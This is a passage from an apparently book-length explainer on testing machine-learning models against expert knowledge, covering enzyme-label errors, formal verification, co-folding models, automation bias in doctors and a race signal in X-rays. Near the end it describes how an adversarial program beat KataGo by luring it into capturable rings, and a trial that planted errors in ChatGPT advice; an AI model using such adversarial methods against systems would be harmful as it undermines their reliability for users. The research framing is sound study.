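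A repeated label can be correct. *E. coli* has 29 known histidine kinases, for example, so a biologist has to know which functions a cell might need many times. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when the network couldn't find useful information in a sequence, it assigned labels that were common in its training data. The original results fit this explanation, since the network scored better on EC numbers with more training examples.

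Developers could find this warning sign without a laboratory by counting how often each label appears in the predictions, then asking a specialist about the most frequent ones.

### Answers that were already in the training data

For 121 of the 453 proteins, the predicted EC number was already in UniProt by August 2024. About 105 of these entries were in the version of UniProt that Kim and colleagues used to build their training data. This is data leakage, because the network may have trained on the EC numbers it was later supposed to predict. The predictions are still correct, but they aren't evidence that the network can predict unknown functions.

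Kim and colleagues had disclosed part of this overlap. They reported that 71 of the proteins had annotations in UniProt, and they excluded such proteins when choosing which to test in the laboratory.

The held-out test was also easier than identifying an unknown protein. The researchers removed duplicate sequences before splitting the collection at random, but very similar enzymes from related species could still end up in both the training and test data. Every EC number in the test data also appeared in the training data. The high score therefore shows that the network can recognise new examples of known functions, but not that it can recognise a function it has never encountered.

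Ma, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *How Not to be Seen* with their own program, EnzPlacer. The program got all four parts of the EC number right for 91% of test enzymes whose numbers had appeared in training. For enzymes whose exact numbers had not appeared in training, the researchers asked only for the first three parts, and the program got these right for 36%.

The second test deliberately used rarer enzymes and the program had trained on far fewer EC numbers, which probably also explains part of the drop. Ma and colleagues couldn't run the same comparison on DeepECtransformer because its developers hadn't released the code needed to retrain it. Iddo Friedberg, a member of their team, also worked on the hand review.

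### Why sensible motifs didn't prevent the errors

Kim and colleagues had also tried to check how their network made its predictions, using attention scores, which show which positions in a sequence the network weights most heavily. For malate dehydrogenase, the high scores fell on the active site and on the places where the enzyme binds a helper molecule. The researchers found recurring stretches of sequence, called motifs, for 2,547 EC numbers, and many matched parts that biologists already knew to be important.

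This was good evidence that the network had learned some real biology. But the motifs came from enzymes labeled in a curated part of UniProt, where the network was most likely to be right. They are weak evidence of how it handles proteins unlike any in its training data.

A network can also highlight a real motif and still predict the wrong function. Kim and colleagues examined the attention scores for YciO and found that the highlighted motifs matched the family that includes TsaC. They took this as a sign that the network had learned to recognize the protein's functional regions. But paralogs inherit these regions from a common ancestor, so the motifs can't show whether YciO still has the ancestral function. To find out, a biologist would look at the differences between YciO and TsaC, such as the charged patch, and at what happens to a cell without TsaC.

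De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues applied a different explanation method, LIME, to the *E. coli* predictions. For correct predictions, a few positions in the sequence, often at known active sites, had a strong effect. For each type of error, the average effect was close to zero along the whole sequence. This fits the idea that the network was often guessing common labels. However, the profiles are averages over groups of different sizes, and averaging over more proteins tends to flatten the peaks. A flat profile might eventually help flag unreliable predictions, but researchers would first need to check that it works for individual proteins.

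### What three laboratory tests could show

Suppose someone had chosen three of the 453 predictions at random. The reviewers contradicted 245 of them, which leaves 208. The chance that all three would come from the 208 is:

208/453 × 207/452 × 206/451 ≈ 0.096

So even with more than half of the predictions contradicted, three random picks would avoid all the contradicted ones about 10% of the time.

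Researchers don't usually know the error rate in advance, so they have to reason in the other direction. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Three successes in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%. Twenty would lower that limit to 14%, and 59 would lower it to just below 5%.

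These calculations assume a simple random sample, which isn't quite how Kim and colleagues chose their proteins. They started with 295 proteins for which only DeepECtransformer had predicted a complete EC number. Of these, they kept the 179 that another program predicted would dissolve in water, since such proteins are easier to test. They then picked three at random, one from each of three broad classes of enzyme.

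The first step made the test harder by removing many predictions that were already in UniProt. Leaving all 136 out of the calculation above lowers the chance of avoiding the contradicted predictions from 10% to about 1%. But the second step may have made the test easier. Many transporters sit in the cell's membrane and don't dissolve well, so this step probably removed some of the proteins with wrongly repeated transport labels. Neither paper reports how many of the 179 predictions were contradicted, so the exact odds are unknown.

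One of the three picks, YciO, was a contradicted prediction, so the sample contained an error that the laboratory test didn't reveal. If a test passes half of all wrong predictions (an invented figure), three random picks from the 453 would all pass about 39% of the time, compared with 10% if the test caught every wrong prediction. Running 59 tests of the same kind would put an upper limit on the share of proteins that lack the predicted activity, but not on the share that, like YciO, have a trace of it while doing a different job in the cell.

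For a well-studied organism like *E. coli*, searching the literature is an easy way to begin. A specialist who looked up five of the 453 predictions at random, and graded them as the reviewers did, would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one that was contradicted.

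## Rules and physical laws as tests

Specialists had to judge each of the 453 protein predictions separately. Other expert knowledge consists of general rules, so a program can check predictions against it. Engineers know, for example, that raising the pressure in a pipe never makes it less likely to burst, all else being equal. A program can search a model's predictions for pairs that break this rule.

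### Three kinds of rule

In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's output for an input x.

An invariance rule requires that an irrelevant change leave the output alone:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

Here x′ is the input after the change, and ε is the largest difference the expert will accept. One such test swaps the metal marker on a chest X-ray. The expert has to know which changes are irrelevant. Mirroring a photograph of a cat doesn't change what it shows, but mirroring a chest X-ray makes the heart appear on the other side, which is a real condition in a few patients.

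A monotonicity rule requires that raising one input never lower the output:

if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other inputs are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Some databases use neural networks to estimate how many records a search will return. Widening a search can't reduce that number, so a network that gives a lower estimate for a wider search has made an error. Rules of this kind, in which an output can move in only one direction as an input increases, often hold only over part of the input's range. For example, a higher body temperature is a bad sign in a patient with a fever but a good one in a patient with hypothermia.

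A bound keeps the output between two limits, a ≤ f(x) ≤ b. A conservation law requires that quantities balance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks that predict how to run an electricity grid. At each junction i, the power supplied minus the power used, Pᵢ, must equal the total flowing out along the connected lines:

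|Pᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ| ≤ ε

A network's outputs are approximate, so the test is whether the worst imbalance stays within the tolerance ε.

### A monotonicity test on an invented model

Suppose a model predicts the percentage chance that a pipe will burst within a year from its pressure p, between 0 and 100 bar:

r(p) = 1 + 0.1p − 0.5 × max(0, p − 62) + 0.6 × max(0, p − 64)

This is a tiny neural network. The function max(0, z), called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks apply it to each of their sums.

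| Pressure (bar) | 50 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk (%) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 9.6 |

The model breaks the engineer's rule that risk should not fall as pressure rises, because its predicted risk drops from 7.2% at 62 bar to 6.4% at 64 bar. A tester who checks only multiples of 10 bar misses this error, since the predicted risk rises at each step. Starting from a different pressure doesn't help, because the dip is too narrow for any 10-bar increase to lower the prediction.

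Smaller steps work better. If the tester picks a random pressure and raises it by 1 bar, the test has about a 2.5% chance of landing on a fall. A hundred of these tests would find at least one fall about 92% of the time. Real models have more inputs, which makes a dip much harder to find. If the dip appeared only when the pipe's age was also within a particular 2.5% of its range, a hundred random tests would find it only about 6% of the time.

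### From sampling to proof

One failed test proves that the model breaks the rule, but many passes show only that failures are uncommon among inputs like the ones sampled.

For the pipe model, an engineer can check the rule at every pressure from 0 to 100 bar. Each ReLU is either off (its output is zero) or on, and the formula is a straight line between the pressures where one switches. Below 62 bar both are off and the slope is 0.1. Between 62 and 64 the first is on and the slope is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. Above 64 both are on and the slope is 0.2. The negative slope breaks the rule. If the −0.5 in the formula were −0.05, the slopes would be 0.1, 0.05 and 0.65, and the rule would hold over the whole range, including at pressures nobody had tried.

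Formal verification means proving that a rule holds for every input in a stated region, or finding an input that breaks it. This is difficult because of the number of cases. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

### The aircraft networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a program that avoids checking most of these combinations. They tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might not fit on certified aircraft hardware, so they replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

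Each network has 300 ReLUs and covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

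One rule is that when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960,
then s(clear) > the lowest of the other four scores

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the other aircraft in radians, and v₁ and v₂ are the two speeds in feet per second. The angle ψ is the other aircraft's heading relative to one's own, so a value near 3.14 means it is flying the opposite way.

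Reluplex looks for a counterexample, an input within these limits for which "clear of conflict" does have the lowest score. It writes the network as a set of equations, with two variables for each ReLU, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out. It then works as follows:

1. It begins with values that satisfy the equations but may break the limits or the ReLU rule that the output equals max(0, input).
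2. It repairs values outside their limits using the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear equations and inequalities.
3. It repairs ReLUs whose two values don't match, which may push other values outside their limits again.
4. If it has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two and searches once with that ReLU on and once with it off.

As it searches, the solver narrows the possible range of each value. If a ReLU's input can only be positive, that ReLU must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to determine the rest. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the rule is proved.

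| Rule | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: the score for "clear" stays at or below 1500 | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Violated by 35, proved for 1 |
| Aircraft ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Aircraft ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all |
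| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |
| Four rules about particular situations | 1 each | All proved |

The violation after "weak left" was a real error in which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also suggested this disagreement, and the researchers said retraining would address it.

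They judged the 35 violations of the "worst score" rule acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That bias explains why some other advice might score best when the intruder is far away, but it is less clear why "clear of conflict" should score worst of the five.

The proofs cover small regions. The proof of the head-on rule covers only aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. It doesn't cover the same encounter at 5,000 feet. The rule also accepts a turn in either direction and doesn't guarantee that following the advice would prevent a collision. Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, so Katz and colleagues don't claim that its answers are mathematically certain.

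Katz and colleagues also tested invariance. For three of five chosen inputs, no change of up to 0.1 in any of the network's input values altered the advice. For the other two, Reluplex found changes of 0.05 or less that did. Each of these tests started from one fixed input. Proving invariance for every starting point means comparing two inputs that can both vary, so Reluplex has to handle two copies of the network, with twice as many ReLUs in total. The researchers managed this only for small networks.

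### How large a network can programs verify?

Developers of verification programs compare them at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year, though one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Like the other leading programs, it calculates upper and lower limits on a network's output and splits the problem when the limits are too loose.

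According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the 2026 competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Each ACAS Xu question had a time limit of about two minutes, whereas Reluplex had needed days of computing for some of its results.

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million. The competition included only 18 questions about VGGNet16, and the easiest concerned changes to a single pixel. α,β-CROWN must have answered at least some of them, because it scored 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400, and a zero on any of the 24 benchmarks would have limited it to 2,300. But a proof about one pixel of one photograph covers far less than a proof about X-rays in general would. The smallest vision-language model in the tests that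 swapped patients' X-rays has about 4 billion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as VGGNet16.

Size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. The competition's vision transformers, a newer type of image network, have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but their designers still had to limit them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. For another benchmark, researchers trained image classifiers specifically to be easy to verify. One classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0%, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. It reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%.

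Verification programs also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the 2026 competition, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. A false proof is detected only if the correct answer is already known or another program finds a counterexample. The competition's organisers eventually want every program to produce a proof that separate software can check.

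A more basic obstacle is that many scientific rules are hard to write as limits on a network's inputs and outputs. For these rules, researchers have to choose cases likely to reveal errors and compare the network's predictions with what they expect from physics.

### Removing a drug's binding site

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models predict a protein's shape and the position of a small molecule attached to it. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that one of these models, AlphaFold3, places 80.5% of molecules within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of the correct position on a standard benchmark, and notes continuing concerns about the training data.

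In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested what AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 predict when the pocket no longer suits the molecule. They used CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket help to hold it.

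The researchers made three versions of the protein by replacing the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. In the first, they used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the contacts. In the second, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily, to fill the pocket. In the third, they replaced each amino acid with a very different one. They also simulated the forces between the atoms to check what physics predicts.

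| Amino acids in the pocket | Time ATP stayed bound in simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | All placed ATP roughly correctly |
| All glycine | 42% | All kept ATP in much the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | Two kept ATP fully in the pocket, and two moved it but still favoured the pocket |
| Dissimilar | 0% | All kept ATP in the pocket |

The phenylalanine and dissimilar versions are the best evidence against the models. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The glycine version is weaker evidence because ATP stayed bound 42% of the time in the simulation, so predicting that it stays in the pocket may not be a mistake.

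CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test with a complex that was not, the protein MEK1 bound to a drug-like molecule. Three of the four models again kept the molecule close to its original position in all three versions. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, had failed to place it correctly even in the unaltered protein.

AlphaFold3 was then run on 285 complexes of a protein and a small molecule. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, it put the molecule in the original position 78% of the time for unaltered proteins and 42% to 52% of the time for altered ones. The alterations did change some predictions, but more than half of the originally correct positions stayed the same.

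The researchers also altered the molecule instead of the pocket. When they replaced ATP's negatively charged part with a positively charged one, the models' predictions barely changed, although the simulation never showed the molecule in its original position. When the molecule carried three positive charges, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket, while the other two models hardly moved it.

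In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which made it bulkier and weakened its hold on its protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose away after the first addition. They describe this as the expected response, but in their own simulation glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% with two. Chai-1 may have been oversensitive to the change.

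They attribute the failures to most of these models relying heavily on a database search for related proteins. The search probably returns the same relatives after 11 of CDK2's roughly 300 amino acids are changed, so the model receives almost the same information as before. This explanation is convincing, and the reliance resembles a shortcut, since a protein's family usually does indicate where ATP binds. This reliance would matter to a drug developer trying to predict whether a mutation in the pocket will stop a drug from working.

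The evidence is limited because the researchers relied on simulations and didn't make the altered proteins in a laboratory. The simulations were also rough, since even the normal protein held its ATP only 61% of the time. In addition, a co-folding model always places the molecule somewhere, so an odd position or a low confidence score is the only way it can indicate that nothing binds.

### Orbits without gravity

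Astronomers could predict the positions of planets long before they could explain them. In the 17th century, Kepler found that planets follow ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses can't solve:

F = G m₁m₂ ÷ r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them, and G is a constant.

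Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn this law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next position in a sequence. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, it should have needed few examples. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

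Next, they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Three of the five left out distance, so a physicist could reject them immediately. For comparison, they trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law.

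The five formulas show that no single simple law fitted the network's predictions. They shouldn't be read as laws that the network uses, since a search program will return some formula even for erratic numbers. A separate test supports the conclusion that the network wasn't following a single law. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 100 small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different arrangements of planets and different answers for similar ones.

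The comparison with the other model was not entirely fair, however. A light planet's mass barely affects its path, but it does affect the force on the planet. The network saw only positions, so it could have inferred a planet's mass only from the slight wobble the planet causes in its sun. The researchers rounded positions to about 0.014 of the distance between the Earth and the Sun, which is nearly three times the wobble Jupiter causes in our Sun. The network may therefore have had little information about mass, which could explain some of its errors, but not why distance was missing from three of the formulas.

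*From Kepler to Newton (2026)*, a follow-up study, accepts that the network failed to learn gravitational force and sets out to explain why.

### When a good model breaks a rule

When a network breaks a rule, the rule itself may be wrong, or it may describe something other than the recorded outcomes. A rule that asthma never lowers the risk of death would have failed on the pneumonia records, because intensive care had lowered the death rate of patients with asthma below that of other patients. Before testing, the expert has to decide whether the rule describes the recorded outcomes or what would happen without treatment.

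Exceptions accepted only after a failure deserve suspicion, because almost any result can be excused that way. If Katz and colleagues had considered beforehand how strongly the networks are biased towards repeating their advice, they could have included this in the "worst score" rule. The rule might then have separated acceptable violations from errors. A developer who finds an exception afterwards can still rewrite the rule and run the test again.

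### Passing every rule with a shortcut

A model that gives every patient a 10% risk passes most of the tests in this section. Its score never falls as age rises, doesn't change with the marker, and is a valid probability. The network that recognised only the hospital would pass nearly as many. It can't break a rule about age because it ignores age, and only a test that changed the marker or another trace of the hospital would catch it. A list of rules, like a list of suspected cues, covers only what somebody thought to include.

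Vafa and colleagues found a subtler case in Othello, a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board. They trained several networks on lists of moves from millions of games. The networks' preferred next moves were legal about 90% of the time or more, so they nearly passed the obvious test of the rules. But when the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, and the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept enough information to choose a legal move without tracking the whole position. Networks whose answers depended less on the actual board did worse on new tasks, such as working out which player had more pieces.

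### Building the rule into training

Developers can also design a model so that it can't break a rule. Masters and colleagues recommend building more physics into co-folding models, and Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravity. Building in a rule can make a model much better when the rule is correct and the data are sound.

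Building a rule into a model can hide a fault in the data. Suppose a company has records of 1,000 pipes at medium pressure, of which 40 burst, and 1,000 at high pressure, of which 20 burst. The high-pressure pipes burst less often because the company inspects them every month and replaces the worn ones. A model without the rule that risk rises with pressure would predict a 4% risk at medium pressure and 2% at high pressure. An engineer would see that this is backwards, ask why, and learn about the inspections.

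Suppose the developers require that the predicted risk never fall as pressure rises. The model then fits the records best by predicting 3% for both groups. It passes the monotonicity test, and a verification program could prove that it always will. But 3% is far too low for a high-pressure pipe that nobody inspects, and the odd result that would have prompted the question is gone. If the company used the model to decide where to cut inspections, it would have no reason to keep inspecting the pipes that need it most.

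Once developers build a rule into a model, they can no longer use that rule to test it, because the model would satisfy the rule whatever the data contained. To use the rule as a test before building it in, they can first train a version without it, show an expert where that version breaks the rule, and add the rule only after someone has explained the violations.

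## When the expert's judgment fails

Nearly every check described so far ends with an expert deciding whether something a model produced is wrong. She may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it, or reject a correct one because it surprises her.

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow a machine's answer over contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

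### Labels that the patients contradicted

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, used an online survey platform to recruit people who said they worked as doctors. After exclusions, one experiment had 105 participants and another had 118.

Each doctor imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug and saw 60 invented patients, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

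The labels had no bearing on recovery. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 70 − 20 = 50 for both groups. In the other, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients who received it | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
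| Useless drug: patients who received it | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' treatment choices help explain the mistake. With the working drug, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. About 19 patients in the "highly sensitive" group would recover, compared with 14 in the other, so a doctor who only counted recoveries would think the labels were right. To find the error, doctors had to compare treated with untreated patients, but the average doctor left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The average rating for the "highly sensitive" group was 69.5, almost exactly the recovery rate of treated patients, so many doctors may have reported that rate without subtracting the recovery rate of untreated patients.

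The doctors' error about the useless drug is harder to excuse, because the average doctor left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, but still rated the drug at 47 for that group.

These experiments don't show that the doctors trusted the labels because they came from AI. No group saw the same patients without labels, or with labels from a human. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using a classification they didn't describe as AI-based. The disease was also fictitious, so the doctors had no medical knowledge to check the label against. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been a sensible response to uncertainty, although that wouldn't explain why the doctors ignored the recoveries in their ratings.

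### Wrong advice about scans

Doctors reading scans have their own knowledge to rely on. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

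When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

That gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and separating them requires knowing how well the doctors do alone. *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma* reports that baseline. Forty-five ophthalmologists graded 120 photographs of the back of the eye, first without help and then, at least a week later, with AI advice that was deliberately wrong 30% of the time. They were right 48.4% of the time alone, 63.9% with correct advice and 47.9% with wrong advice, so on average wrong advice left their accuracy roughly unchanged. But the unaided figure covers all the photographs,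 so it is only an approximate baseline for those that later came with wrong advice.

AI advice can also affect where a doctor looks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another study, in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time, which gave them less chance to apply their knowledge.

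Experience sometimes protects people completely from the AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 brain scans as normal without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal both times. The study had only nine readers, so it can't outweigh the mammography results, but the effect varies with the task.

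The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The last increase wasn't statistically significant. Developers often hope that heat maps will help doctors judge an AI's advice, but these averages over all the scans don't show whether the heat maps helped when the prediction was wrong.

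### Chatbots with planted errors

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, which could make their errors more convincing. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of this, and NEJM Clinician summarises the results. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors.

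About 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower. The researchers chose the errors, so the result wouldn't change much even if newer models make fewer mistakes. The 20 hours of training didn't make the physicians immune, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all of them had taken the course.

Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. A classifier could hardly distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so the doctors weren't copying its assessments wholesale. But this test compares the two sets of notes overall and could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor adopted a wrong assessment.

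### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, call it algorithmic aversion.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model as well as their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who could use it gained very little of its advantage.

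*Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* counts 359 cases in which an AI was right and the physician disagreed. The physicians' final diagnosis was still wrong in 170 of them, and in 160 when the AI also explained its answer.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians recorded a diagnosis from a picture of the ear before seeing the AI's. They disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its answer in 395 of those. They were right to switch in 379 of the 395 cases. When they did not switch, their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of 104 cases.

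The AI was therefore wrong in at least 49 of the conflicts (16 + 33), and the clinicians followed it in 16 of those, which is at most a third. When it was right, they followed it at least 84% of the time. They seem to have judged fairly well when to trust it, though they still rejected too much good advice.

### A signal that radiologists can't see

In all these studies, the doctors judged features their profession knows about. A network can also use a real pattern that no expert has noticed.

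In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. (The 2022 journal version lists Gichoya as first author.) Radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in a chest X-ray, although the researchers didn't ask any radiologists to guess. A standard network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out chest X-rays from three collections, and 0.96 to 0.98 when trained on one collection and tested on another.

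A radiologist who heard this might suspect a shortcut, such as a marker or a difference in body size. The researchers tested many such explanations:

- Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a list of the patient's diagnoses with at most 0.61.
- Dimming the brightest parts of the image, to remove information about bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.94 or more.
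- Blacking out any one of nine squares of the image hardly changed the result.
- Networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays.

The source of the signal remained unknown. Banerjee and colleagues concede that it might be a combination of small differences, perhaps including how staff took the images. But a signal specific to one hospital would be unlikely to work at Emory, Stanford and a Boston hospital. An expert who dismissed the result because she couldn't see the signal would have been wrong.

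Using a real signal can still cause harm. If doctors have missed more disease in Black patients than in White ones, the labels will understate Black patients' risk, as they did for women in the clinic example. A network that can detect race may then give Black patients lower scores when an X-ray is inconclusive. A radiologist who compares the score with the X-ray can't catch the error, because she can't see the cue the network uses to detect race. She could still ask for the scores to be compared, by race, with a better measure of illness, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the program that predicted costs.

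It's less clear how often disease detectors use this signal. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race. This layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. They consider it likely that such networks use race in their decisions, but this test shows only that the information is available. In the OSCAR study, a network trained on balanced data also retained a lot of information about patients' sex.

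### A mistake that an amateur can see

Even after a result like this, an expert shouldn't defer to every model with a strong record. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, shows why. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses by playing against a fixed copy of it. This attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

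The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was playing at a level well above the best human players, even though amateurs can beat the attacker. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then lost almost every game, but after more training it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two other repairs, training new attackers against each. The table shows the attackers that used some form of the ring trick. More look-ahead makes the program stronger.

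| Repair | Look-ahead steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network (vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder but did not prevent them. After nine rounds, the program could beat every attacker it had trained against, yet it still lost to attacks that used a slightly different ring. To a human player, the rings differ only subtly, and the defence is much the same. Tseng and colleagues describe the ring as a feature that "amateur humans easily learn".

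Professionals had used KataGo to analyse games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before a computer search found it. People could then see what was wrong.

The 97.3% figure is KataGo's failure rate when an attacker steers the game towards these positions, not its failure rate in ordinary play. Patients don't steer a model towards its errors, but hospitals do see unusual patients, and a high average score is weak evidence of how well a model handles them. Even a model that outperforms specialists on hard cases should therefore be tested on simple, unusual cases that a student could answer.

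### When experts disagree

The ophthalmologists in the glaucoma study graded the photographs correctly less than half the time when working alone. The four grades were equally common, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. If one of these doctors disagrees with a model, that alone is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

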